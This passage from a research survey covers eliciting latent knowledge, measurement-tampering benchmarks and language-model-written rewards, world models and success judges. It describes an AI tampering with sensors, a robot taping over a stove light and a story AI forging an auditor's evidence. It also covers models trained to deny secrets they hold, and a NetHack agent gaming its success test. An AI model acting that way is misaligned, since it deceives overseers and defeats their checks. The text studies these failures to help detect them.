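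A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* considers the question important but not very new, since De Blanc had already described an "ontological crisis" in which an agent replaces its own model of the world. The reviewer mainly objects that people's models change as they learn, so a utility function should apply to every model a person might come to accept. The reviewer proposes starting with a coarse model and defining a reward r on its states. Each detailed model has a map ι from its states to the coarse ones, and the reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). For the stove, the coarse states could be "safe to leave" and "not safe to leave", and gas, electric and induction hobs would each have their own map. The robot could then change its theory of stoves without changing its goal. This is a clean way to state the pointers problem, but somebody still has to supply ι for a model that nobody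 wrote.

### Making a model report what is behind the sensors

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, asked a narrower question. If the machine's model contains the fact people care about, how can they train the machine to report it when they can't check the answer? According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning how to map between the machine's model and a person's.

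ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's variable for the diamond and uses it to answer. A *human simulator* predicts what the cameras will show and answers with what a person would conclude from the pictures. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") raises the worry that a search for any mapping that fits the training data will find the human simulator.

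In the stove robot example, when the light is dark on an ordinary day, the robot and the householder both put the chance of a hot burner at 0.027, so a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer. After the robot has taped over the light, the direct translator would report the robot's probability, which is now 0.2, and the human simulator would report the householder's, which is still 0.027. No amount of training on ordinary days can distinguish the two reporters.

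More sensors would help, and ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls it sensible to install many independent cameras that watch each other. But a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case. ARC also considers it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it.

ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is happening. For example, the camera might show the same dark light on two evenings, one with a cold burner and the other with a hot burner and tape over the light. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both evenings, while a direct translator can give different ones. But a reporter could also earn this reward without answering truthfully, for instance by changing its answer with the time of day.

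### Tests with tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets for scoring methods on a problem of this kind. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true label. In a *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth. In an *untrusted* set, they are sometimes all yes when the truth is no, a case Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. The detector trains on the text and measurements of both sets, but not on the true labels.

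One dataset consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. The program then prints the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the code that reports shine and contents. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 action templates that never lead to tampering and 76 that can. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

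Another dataset contains stories written by GPT-4, a language model, about an AI with a profit target. In each story, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews the transactions. In some, the AI plans to forge what the auditor finds. GPT-4 also labels each story with what the auditor would conclude and whether the money is really there. Of the 3,825 training stories, 13% are fake positives. Some honest stories include hacking or identity theft to make real profit, so detecting crime is not enough to detect forgery.

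The score is the probability that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so chance is 0.5. A detector that had only learned to predict the measurements would tend to rate real and fake positives alike. This is the human simulator's mistake, and the trusted set can't correct it because "all measurements are positive" and "the diamond is there" agree on every trusted example.

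Roger and colleagues report techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fall short of the best possible performance. They also found that training on the true labels makes the diamond task easy, so the model can evidently learn to recognise a missing diamond, and the hard part is getting it to do so without those labels. The evidence is limited because people wrote the tampering by hand instead of having an AI learn it by pursuing a reward, and because GPT-4's judgments serve as the ground truth for the stories.

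A later experiment tests whether investigators can extract a fact that a model represents but won't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Models in one family reply as if the user is female, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Another language model, acting as auditor, then used various techniques to try to guess the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques relied on *prefilling*, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

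This is encouraging for facts that fit into an ordinary sentence. However, the researchers planted these secrets, so they could check the auditor's guesses. ARC's problem is harder because nobody can check the guesses, and because the machine's variable may have no short English name that prefilling an answer could elicit.

### Features in place of state sequences

If the machine doesn't report the state, the designer can try to correct for what the evaluator believed about it. Lang and colleagues did this with a matrix of the evaluator's beliefs about whole sequences of states, but that matrix would be impractical to write down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces the sequences with *features*, the high-level properties of a trajectory that a person cares about.

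Their model of the evaluator has four parts:

- a set of features;
- an *ontology* λ, which gives the true strength of each feature in each trajectory;
- a *feature belief function* ε, which gives the strength that she believes each feature has after seeing an observation;
- a set of permitted weights, for anything the designer already knows about her values.

If wᵢ is the weight she gives to feature i, the true return of a trajectory s and her score for an observation o are

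G(s) = Σᵢ λᵢ(s) wᵢ

score(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) wᵢ

The same weights appear in the human evaluator's scores and in the true returns, so the designer can learn them from the scores and use them to compute the returns. The evaluator doesn't need to be able to compute λ. For example, if one feature is "this proof is correct", λ contains the right answer even when she can't check the proof.

More than one set of weights may fit the scores. Lang and Forré call the model *complete* if all permitted weights that fit the scores give the same return for every possible trajectory. The model is guaranteed to be complete if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the feature beliefs the human forms from the observations.

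### Two features and three observations

Suppose the householder cares about two features, "burner off" with weight 1 and "freezer thawed" with weight −2. The designer doesn't know the weights. The robot can turn the knob, which has true features (1, 0) and a return of 1, or cut the power to the house, which has true features (1, 1) and a return of −1. (The small penalties for effort don't matter here.) A power cut turns off the stove's light, and the householder doesn't think of the freezer.

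| What she sees | Belief in "burner off" | Belief in "freezer thawed" | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark light | 0.973 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Lit light | 0.308 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Photo of a puddle by the freezer | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

With only the two views of the light, the equations are 0.973w₁ = 0.973 and 0.308w₁ = 0.308, so w₁ = 1, but w₂, the weight for a thawed freezer, can take any value. A weight of +5 fits her scores perfectly, yet a robot trained on it would cut the power before every outing. The model is incomplete because no weighted sum of (0.973, 0) and (0.308, 0) equals (1, 1).

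The photo adds the equation 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −0.2, which gives w₂ = −2. This completes the model, so the designer can compute the return of −1 for cutting the power, although she has never recognised a power cut and isn't sure the puddle came from the freezer.

This depends on knowing what she believed. A standard RLHF system assumes that she saw everything, so it would find the same score of 0.973 for a dark light after the knob and after the power cut, and conclude that thawing the freezer doesn't matter.

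Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. An evaluator misses a security hole in one of four programs, and a reward function that favours security holes fits all her scores. Adding a fifth program in which she does notice a hole removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the other one. So she can overlook some problems as long as her scores include enough cases in which she recognises each kind. Prior knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. If the designer already knew that the family minds a thawed freezer twice as much as it likes a cold burner, the two views of the light would be enough.

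### Covering her concepts with the machine's

No designer has a complete list of the householder's features, let alone her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can replace hers. One model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and scores that the other can. They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any permitted weights in it that fit her scores give the true returns, so the designer never has to write down the householder's concepts.

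Suppose the robot's model has these variables:

- burner off and freezer cold;
- burner off and freezer thawed;
- burner on and freezer thawed.

None of the robot's three variables means "burner off", but adding the first two gives that feature, and adding the last two gives "freezer thawed". This is a *linear ontology translation*, a fixed rule that expresses each of her features as a weighted sum of the machine's. To guarantee covering, the rule must also recover her beliefs. If she treats the burner and the freezer as independent, her beliefs in the robot's variables after seeing the photo are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The sums are then 0.8 for "burner off" and 0.5 for "freezer thawed", which match her beliefs about those features.

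A machine's model that covers the human's can be more ambiguous than hers. The correct weights for the robot's variables, 1, −1 and −2, give the photo its score of −0.2. But so do the weights 1, 1 and −10, which make cutting the power as good as turning the knob. These three observations make her model complete but not the robot's. To remove the ambiguity, the designer could collect another photo that leaves her with different probabilities. He could also require the weight for "burner off and freezer thawed" to equal the sum of the other two, which leaves only the correct answer.

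Lang and Forré apply such a restriction to a two-by-two grid where a hand has to press a button. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell an arrangement from its mirror image. A model that treats every arrangement separately is ambiguous, because it could reward pressing in one arrangement and punish it equally in the mirror image without changing her scores. The ambiguity disappears if the designer assumes the evaluator doesn't care about orientation.

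The translation has to be linear, and even simple concepts can violate this requirement. Suppose the robot's variables are "knob at off" and "power cut", each 1 if true and 0 if false. The burner is off if either is true. A weighted sum must give each variable a weight of 1 to be correct when only one is true, but it then gives 2 instead of 1 when both are. Lang and Forré leave non-linear versions to later work.

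### Building the cover from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest using a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model, as a practical covering model. They would discard its output stage and treat its internal activity as the list of features. The designer would run the model on what the evaluator saw and fit linear weights to her scores. He would then run it on the full trajectory and apply the same weights to get the return.

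In the CUDA example, this would mean fitting the weights to the log and then applying them to the full record of what the agent did. A failure missing from the log would appear in the full record and get the same low weight that was fitted from the evaluator's scores for failures she could see.

All this requires the model's internal activity, when it reads the log, to match what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and suggest three ways to achieve the match. If the evaluator only lacks information, the designer can give the same model the same observations she sees. If she also misunderstands what she sees, he could add a prompt that tells the model to think like a typical human evaluator. He could also use a version saved earlier in training, in the hope that it misunderstands the same things.

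Even in the simplest case, the model's beliefs can differ from the householder's. She doesn't know that the robot has tape, so a model that raises the probability of tape when the light is dark won't match her belief of 0.973. The proposal also needs the evaluator to give numerical scores, because comparisons leave an unknown constant in the scores, and with a typical foundation model this constant can distort the returns of full trajectories.

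Lang and Forré report no experiments. They recommend starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers know, so that the researchers can compare theory with results.

Another proposal, from researchers in active inference, is *aligned structure learning*, in which an agent learns a model of the world that includes other agents with their own models and preferences. The robot would then represent the householder's concept of "off" as part of its model of her. It would still have to work out which part of its own model of the kitchen the concept corresponds to.

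### Do models trained on human text already have the concepts?

An optimist can argue that the translation already exists, because people wrote the training text and a model that predicts it well has to keep track of the things they write about. Lang and Forré cite many studies that find human concepts as linear patterns in language models' internal activity. They draw particular support from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express this activity as a combination of components, many of which people can interpret. The easy result with true labels on the diamond programs also supports this view.

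Lang and Forré's theorem requires an exact translation of every feature that affects the return, not just many recognisable concepts. They assume that a sufficiently capable model will have such a translation. ARC's worry also applies here, because training can produce kinds of understanding that human scientific inquiry wouldn't reach with similar computing power. For example, a component that people can label "stove off" might classify a plate as off when it has no current but is still hot.

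Lang and Forré cite studies in which a model's internal activity sometimes reveals whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false, although other researchers interpret such findings differently. This would help someone build a direct translator, but it would be a problem for the proposal, which relies on a prompt to make the model think like a mistaken evaluator. The prompt might change the output while the internal activity still tracks the truth. In the proposal's favour, Lang and Forré mention a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, whose internal activity also helped to predict human brain activity in the same tasks.

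A good language model very likely has usable concepts for burners and freezers. The experiments with tampered measurements suggest that it is harder to attach a reward to such a concept when what people would conclude from the sensors fits the training data equally well. The concept also has to be linked to a variable in the robot's own model, which may have learned from camera images alone. This link isn't needed if a language model writes the robot's model as a program and names the hidden variables.

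## Having a language model write the specification

A language model can write the robot's world model as a program that names the burner, but the program can still be wrong about how burners behave or what the family wants.

Most systems of this kind run the same loop. An engineer gives the language model a description of the task and a list of the variables and actions that the code may use. The model returns a goal, a reward function or a whole POMDP. Software runs the result and sends any errors back to the model for correction, repeating until the code passes the tests or the budget runs out. Errors that no test detects are never sent back, so the quality of the final specification depends heavily on the choice of tests.

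### Reward code

Early work, from 2023 and 2024, concentrated on reward functions for simulated robots. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) has the model write the reward function in four steps. The model summarises the available observations and functions, describes the skill in words, and breaks it into stages with dos and don'ts for each. Finally, it writes a Python function with every number as an adjustable input.

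The weak point is the numbers the model chooses for the reward function. Zeng and colleagues mention a model that set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk and, when asked why, answered that the value was arbitrary. A system called Text2Reward dealt with such errors by letting people comment on the robot's behaviour. Another, Eureka, had the model write several reward functions at once, trained a policy on each, and returned the success rates so that the model could improve the code. Zeng and colleagues had the model rank the robot's attempts, then adjusted the numbers until the reward function gave the same ranking. They report that training went better this way than with fixed numbers on nine simulated tasks.

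None of these remedies reliably finds a missing condition. Eureka needs a success test, which is already a specification, and for the stove that test would have to detect whether the burner was off. In the ranking method, the model ranks descriptions built from the features that the reward function computes, so if the function leaves out the freezer, the descriptions do too.

### The stove in code

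Suppose the model gets the sentence "leave with the stove off" and a list containing only the light and the robot's actions. It might write this:

```python
PENALTY = {"wait": 0.0, "turn_knob": 0.05, "tape": 0.01}

def reward(light, action):
    value = 1.0 if light == "dark" else 0.0
    return value - PENALTY[action]
```

The code runs, but like the earlier reward for a dark light, it ranks taping over the light first. The model had little choice, since the burner wasn't on its list. The correction adds the burner as a hidden variable and averages over the belief:

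```python
def reward(burner, action):
    value = 1.0 if burner == "off" else 0.0
    return value - PENALTY[action]

def expected_reward(belief, action):
    return sum(p * reward(burner, action)
               for burner, p in belief.items())
```

Here `belief` holds the probabilities of "on" and "off" after the action. Turning the knob now ranks first if those probabilities account for the tape. The language model therefore also has to specify how actions change the burner, how the light depends on the burner and the tape, and how often the burner starts out on.

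### Code that runs and code that is right

A designer may want a logical goal instead of a reward function, but the same sentence can translate into several formulas, such as "whenever the family is out, the burner is off" and "at some point the family is out and the burner is off". The first holds if the family never leaves home, and the second can hold even if the robot turns the burner back on after the family has gone. Software can confirm that both formulas are well formed and use only known variables, but it can't determine which one the family meant.

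Measuring how often a model gets the meaning right requires a correct answer to compare with. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) has one for a puzzle called Block, in which a gripper sorts six numbered blocks among three columns but sees only the column it is at and the block it holds. The paper compares each model-written program with the real puzzle in all 423,360 combinations of state and action. It counts a program as exact if its transitions, rewards and observations all match the puzzle's.

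With a neutral sentence in place of the task description, only three of ten programs ran, and one was exact. With the full description, 18 of 50 answers (36%) to the same request were exact. Removing the comments from the code template broke only the reward function. None of the ten programs written without comments in the template was exact, but seven still had the right transitions.

These rates are rough. A separate audit in the same paper found that 44 of 50 Block programs were exact, which is hard to reconcile with those programs winning 49% of episodes. The audit also found large differences between tasks, with 40 of 49 programs exact for a grid of four rooms but only 5 of 50 for a grid with lava. All these figures are for programs, and translating preferences into logical goals could be easier or harder.

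### POMDP programs with the hidden states revealed

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes POMDP Coder, a system that has a language model write a POMDP as four short Python functions, which define the starting state, transitions, observations and reward. The system starts with ten recordings of a person doing the task and a list of the fields that make up a state, an action and an observation. The functions can include randomness, such as a light that gives the correct signal with probability 0.9.

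The system scores each function by its *coverage*:

coverage = (recorded outcomes that the function can produce) / (all recorded outcomes)

If the function never produces some recorded outcome, the system shows the model that outcome next to what the function produced instead, and prompts it to repair the function. The system keeps every version and favours high-coverage ones when choosing which to repair next. It stops at full coverage or after 25 repairs. A planner then uses the four functions to act, and the system adds the new recording to the data for the next round.

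Coverage gives the language model clear feedback, but it ignores how probable each outcome is. A program in which the stove's light is right half the time can produce every reading, so it has the same coverage as one in which the light is right nine times in ten. A robot using the first program would learn nothing from the light, so its belief would stay at 0.2 and it would always turn the knob, earning 0.95 instead of 0.967. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage favours overly broad distributions. They tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the model to interpret.

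POMDP Coder matched or beat every baseline on the problem with the tiger and the two doors, a rock-sampling problem, and five grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the grid. The baselines included copying the human's actions, estimating probabilities from frequency tables, and having the language model choose each action directly. A version that learned only from the human recordings walked into lava because it hadn't learned that lava was deadly, and one that used only its own experience rarely learned what a key was for.

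Some of the functions didn't generalise. On the grid with a locked door, the function for the starting state covered 88% of the training data but only 24% of the test data.

A four-legged robot also searched two real rooms for an apple. In the recordings, the apple was always on one of three cabinets in the small room and one of five round tables in the large room. The program captured these patterns, so the robot searched more efficiently than one that assumed the apple could be anywhere. The robot without these patterns still found the apple in all ten runs in the small room and eight of ten in the large one, so its poor prior mostly made the search longer.

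POMDP Coder needs the true hidden states after each episode. These were easy to get for the apple, since finding it reveals where it was. For the stove, somebody would have to check the burner after every outing.

### POMDP programs from observations alone

Six and colleagues remove that requirement. Their system, Pinductor, gets recorded observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode signals, but no hidden states. It also gets a task description and a list of the fields in a state, so a person has already decided that the state includes the burner.

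Without the true states, Pinductor scores a program by how well the program's own beliefs explain the observations:

1. It draws a set of possible starting states from the program.
2. It moves each one forward with the program's transition function and the recorded action.
3. It predicts an observation for each state and measures its distance d from the recorded observation.
4. It gives each state a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where κ sets how much a mismatch matters. The weighted states form the new belief Q.

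Apart from a constant, the score is then

score = average over recordings of Σₜ Σₛ Qₜ(s) × (−dₜ(s) / κ)

The weights are necessary because model-written programs usually predict a single observation for each state. Without the weights, one false alarm from the stove's light would give a whole recording a probability of zero.

Suppose the program predicts a lit light for a hot burner and a dark one for a cold burner, and two of ten starting states have a hot burner. Let d be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With κ = 0.2, the value used for the grid worlds, a dark reading lowers the belief that the burner is hot to 0.0017, but the correct figure is 0.027. In effect, κ sets the error rate assumed for the light, and an engineer chose it by hand. A κ of about 0.46 would match the real light.

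The score can also favour a wrong prior. For a single look at the stove's light, a program with the correct prior of 0.2 scores −0.040 on average, while one with a prior of 0.5 scores −0.033, which is better. The score uses the belief after it has shifted towards the states that fit the reading, so the prior probability of those states hardly matters. Six and colleagues note that their score isn't the probability of the data under the program, which would have favoured the correct prior here.

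The repair request contains the program's score, its worst predictions, any runtime errors, and situations where the candidate programs predict different outcomes. The system then picks its final program from those with nearly the best score.

Pinductor was tested on grid worlds like those of the earlier study, on Block and on the game Minesweeper. After their initial training, Pinductor and POMDP Coder each interacted with every task for three episodes. DreamerV3, a neural-network agent that learns its own world model, had the same initial recordings and 1,000 further episodes. The table gives the share of episodes won on five of the tasks.

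| Method | Lava | Locked door | Four rooms | Block | Minesweeper, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinductor | 83% | 53% | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| POMDP Coder, with hidden states | 90% | 70% | 60% | 100% | 67% |
| Correct program, same planner | 90% | 100% | 80% | 97% | 60% |
| DreamerV3 | 39% | 87% | 91% | 75% | 20% |
| Language model acting directly, partial view | 10% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Language model acting directly, full view | 0% | 0% | 11% | 97% | 83% |

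Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder in most of the grid worlds, although it had less information. Each Pinductor figure comes from only 30 episodes, so small differences mean little. The repair loop mattered a great deal, since programs written in a single request, without repair, won only 8% of episodes on the lava grid and 5% in the four rooms. The choice of language model mattered too, and programs from a smaller one won only 10% on the lava grid. On the harder Minesweeper boards, even the correct program hardly ever won, so those boards are a poor test of program quality.

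### Where the wrong programs went wrong

Pinductor's losses on Block came mainly from one mistake. In the wrong programs, a gripper that tries to move past the end of the row reappears at the other end, instead of staying where it is as in the real puzzle. None of the 780 recorded steps included such a move, so both versions fitted the data. Exact programs controlled 63% of the episodes and won 95% of those, while the wrong ones won none. In three of the ten runs, the program was exact at first, but later repairs introduced the mistake.

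On the lava grid, half of the final programs were wrong but performed almost as well as the exact ones, with an average reward of 0.457 against 0.514. The wrong programs don't let the agent enter lava, while in the real grid entering lava ends the episode with no reward, so a planner goes around the lava in both cases.

In the stove example, this mistake would be dangerous. If the program treated it as impossible for the family to leave while the burner is on, the robot would conclude once they had gone out that the burner must be off, and wouldn't check. Someone reading only the reward function would miss the mistake, because the program encodes what the family wants as a fact about the world.

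### What recorded rewards leave out

Neither system shows that a language model can identify what people want. In both, the recordings include rewards from the environment, and the model can revise its reward function until the function matches them. The prompts also describe the goal. The Block prompt gives the target arrangement and the reward of 1 for reaching it, and the Minesweeper prompt includes the rule that safe clicks earn reward and clicking a mine loses it. These experiments measure skill at modelling an environment. A family has no log of correct rewards for its stove, and making one would be most of the work of specifying what the family wants.

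Pinductor's score also leaves out the reward function on every task except Minesweeper, so two programs that differ only in their rewards get the same score. The language model receives information about reward mismatches only through the notes in the repair request.

In another test, Six and colleagues removed the rewards, end-of-episode signals and descriptions, and asked the model to work out each environment from actions and observations. It recognised Block's stacks and its pick-up and put-down actions every time, and it usually identified the key and the door. It never identified lava as a hazard. The model may well know that lava is dangerous, but because the objects appeared as number codes, it couldn't tell from the recordings alone which squares to avoid.

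### Tracking the hidden state without a program

A simpler design omits the program and has the language model track the hidden state from the history of actions and observations. The last two rows of the table test this. On the lava grid, the model did no better with a full view than with a partial one, so its poor results there don't show that it lost track of the state. On Block, however, it won 97% of episodes with a full view and 50% with a partial one. The correct program also won 97% with the partial view, so that view contained enough information, but the model often failed to use it.

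*Belief-State Engine* tests a remedy in which ordinary software computes the belief by Bayes' rule from a known POMDP. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities and chooses an action. In one baseline, the model received only the latest reading, and in the other it kept its own written summary of its belief. All three versions used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

On the tiger problem, the version with computed beliefs opened the right door in 38 of 40 episodes, and each baseline did so in 32. Both baselines always opened a door after the first reading, which has an expected reward of −6.5. With computed beliefs, the model listened 1.45 more times on average before it chose. The written summary did not help, and its recorded belief stayed at 50/50 throughout, although the scoring also counted any summary without readable probabilities as 50/50.

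The advantage is less certain than it looks, because a second run with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes, or 84%. On a larger task, an attack on six computers that might be vulnerable, the returns were too noisy to distinguish the three versions, though the written summary had the highest average. The experimenters planned six baselines but could run only these two. One of those they dropped would have given the model a running log of its past actions, observations and reasoning. These results are weak evidence about how well models track hidden states unaided, especially newer models.

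### A compiler between the model and the reward

Designers can also restrict what the model writes. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to help a robot recover from mistakes such as putting broccoli in the wrong dish. The model watches recordings of failed attempts and fills in a form with the type of failure, the stage of recovery, the objects involved, its confidence, and the reward components to switch on. It chooses these components from a library of four, for moving closer, grasping, placing and closing, and doesn't write any formulas or numerical rewards.

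A conventional program, the *reward compiler*, turns the form into a reward. It checks that the type of failure is in its catalogue and that the confidence and the chosen components meet set thresholds. It then matches the named objects to objects in the simulator, where an object the model had invented would have no match. For the misplaced broccoli, the grasping component gets the gripper and the broccoli, and the placing component gets the broccoli and the correct dish. The compiler also adds stage conditions, so that the robot gets no reward for placing an object before grasping it.

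In simulation, the robot's original policy succeeded in 36.7% of trials across three tasks. Rewards for the specific failure raised this to 48.3%, and adding the stage conditions raised it to 66.7%. On a physical robot, the full system succeeded in 61.7% of trials. Hu and colleagues didn't test a version without the compiler's checks, so these figures don't show how much the checks contribute. If the model reports an unfamiliar type of failure during use, the system leaves the original policy in control.

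During training, the simulator supplies the true state for the reward, while the robot has to act on what it sees. For the stove, this would let the designer reward a cold burner directly. But the compiler can check only whether an object exists, not whether it is the one people care about. A form that named the stove's light instead of the burner could pass, because the light exists too.

### Errors to look for

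The program may check a *visible proxy* instead of the hidden condition, as the first version of the code did with the light. The variable names may not reveal this, because the program may define `burner_off` as "the light is dark". A checker can detect the substitution by setting the burner and the light separately, including a hot burner with a dark light, and seeing which one changes the reward.

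An *omitted condition*, such as the freezer, is harder to find because no line of code is wrong. Recorded data won't show it either, unless someone has already cut the power during a recording. The system can compute several different high-scoring plans and show them to the family before the robot carries any out. A plan that begins at the fuse box should prompt somebody to mention the freezer.

The program may also contain an *invented variable*. Some stoves switch themselves off after a while, so the language model might add an automatic shut-off that this stove doesn't have. Waiting would then look safe, and recordings shorter than the supposed delay wouldn't contradict it. A checker should look for evidence of each hidden variable, and test any that makes doing nothing look safer.

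A *wrong prior* does more harm when it is too low than when it is too high. If the program starts with a 0.5 chance that the burner is on, the robot turns the knob every time and still earns 0.95. If it starts with 0.005, even a lit light raises the chance to only 0.043, below the 0.05 at which turning the knob becomes worthwhile, so the robot ignores the light and earns 0.80. The family can test the prior by feeling the burner before each of its next fifty outings. If 0.2 is right, they should find it hot about ten times, and if 0.005 is right, probably never.

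## Having a language model judge the outcome

After the robot has acted, someone has to decide whether the stove is off. A robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and paying people to review them all is expensive, so researchers often give the recording and the instruction to a vision-language model instead. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists four uses for the model's answers: as rewards in training, as a filter on training data, as a way to rank policies, and as a signal that the robot should try again. Most systems treat these answers as the truth, and few researchers test the model much beforehand.

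Like the householder at her office, the judge sees the stove's light and not the burner.

### Ways to ask

A designer can get a judgment from the model in several ways:

- The model answers yes or no to "Did the robot leave with the stove off?" The designer can also use the probability that the model gives to "yes".
- The model rates the finished attempt, for example from 1 to 5.
- The model estimates progress every few frames, so that the agent gets reward along the way.
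- The model takes the evaluator's place in RLHF and picks the better of two attempts. Its choices may reflect its own values.
- One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the sentence "the stove is off". The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way.

The cosine method takes little compute, but it rewards a scene for resembling the description. A kitchen with an unlit light resembles "the stove is off" even when the burner is on.

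Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* and found that building a reward model from pairwise choices worked across the widest range of tasks. The language models they tested are now well out of date, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

The pairwise method had already worked in NetHack, a dungeon game with very long tasks. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had a language model choose between pairs of the game's text messages and trained an agent on the resulting reward. The agent got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. In another task, an agent trained on both the language model's reward and the task's own reward had to find a character called the Oracle. It learned to make its character hallucinate so that another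 monster would appear on the screen as the Oracle. The test for success relied on what the screen showed, so this counted as finding the Oracle.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested which kind of judgement from a vision-language model is best for training a robot. They fine-tuned a model on videos from three simulated tasks to predict one of three things: success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a five-level progress score. Robots trained on either progress score learned nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Robots trained on the success-or-failure predictions did clearly worse. A plausible reason is that a mistaken progress score is often only one level off, while a mistaken verdict of success is completely wrong.

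However, progress scores need visible stages. A video can show the robot walking to the stove and reaching for the knob, but the burner has no visible stage between on and off.

### How often the judges are right

FailBench is the broadest test of yes-or-no judgments so far. It contains 2,197 attempts at handling objects from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Each attempt has an instruction, a recording and a success-or-failure label from whoever collected the data. Three quarters of the failures were unintended, such as a peg stopping just short of its hole, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used staged or edited failures from a single laboratory.

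Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 judges: six general-purpose models, two models trained for robot work, and five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, so chance is 0.50. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when most attempts are failures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the fine-tuned models, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on data in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a judge that labelled every attempt a failure would have scored almost as high. In the FailBench sample from that data, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

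| Judge | Average over 13 sources | Assembly | Staged mistakes from the RoboFAC data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Guardian (fine-tuned) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The best judge is wrong about one time in four. The averages hide a large spread, though, since the same model can score 0.95 on one source and 0.58 on another. No judge scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks, in which a person steers an arm to fit small parts into a board. (Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run with more deterministic settings, so 0.60 isn't a hard ceiling.)

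Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the judges do well when success depends on which object moved and badly when it depends on contact, such as whether the gripper's jaws closed on anything. The assembly scores support this, but the general rule is based on an informal reading of a small share of the errors, which they say is not a measurement.

It also isn't clear how much of the problem is due to the model. A few pixels may separate a peg in its hole from one resting on the rim, and some recordings may show no difference at all. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which could settle such cases, but the judges received only pictures. Scoring people who watch the same recordings would show how well the outcome can be judged from pictures alone.

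### Whether special training helps

In FailBench, all five fine-tuned judges scored below the general-purpose models they started from. RoboReward-8B, for example, scored 0.62, while its starting model scored 0.68. Guardian came closest to matching its starting model, but only because two of FailBench's sources were Guardian's own. Without those sources, Guardian scored 0.60 and its starting model scored 0.64.

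Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward-8B, report the opposite. Their benchmark has 2,831 episodes, each with a progress score from 1 to 5. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 points. The model it was trained from was off by 0.89 and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.92.

This is partly because the benchmark resembles the training data. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues made their own failures. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a pepper going into a pot became a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. They used the same procedure to make the training and test examples, although the two sets shared no task descriptions. People then checked every test example.

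The scoring differs too. FailBench includes 100 clips from the RoboReward benchmark, half scored 5 and half scored 2 or 3. On these clips, Gemini 3 Flash separated successes from failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the fine-tuned RoboReward-8B. RoboReward-8B seems to have learned the five-point scale better than it learned which score marks a finished task. For the stove, all that matters is whether the task is finished.

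The benchmark may also overstate the performance of one general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini. The model came second, ahead of the larger GPT-5, but it had also planned the altered instructions and checked the labels, and the people who did the final check could read its reasoning.

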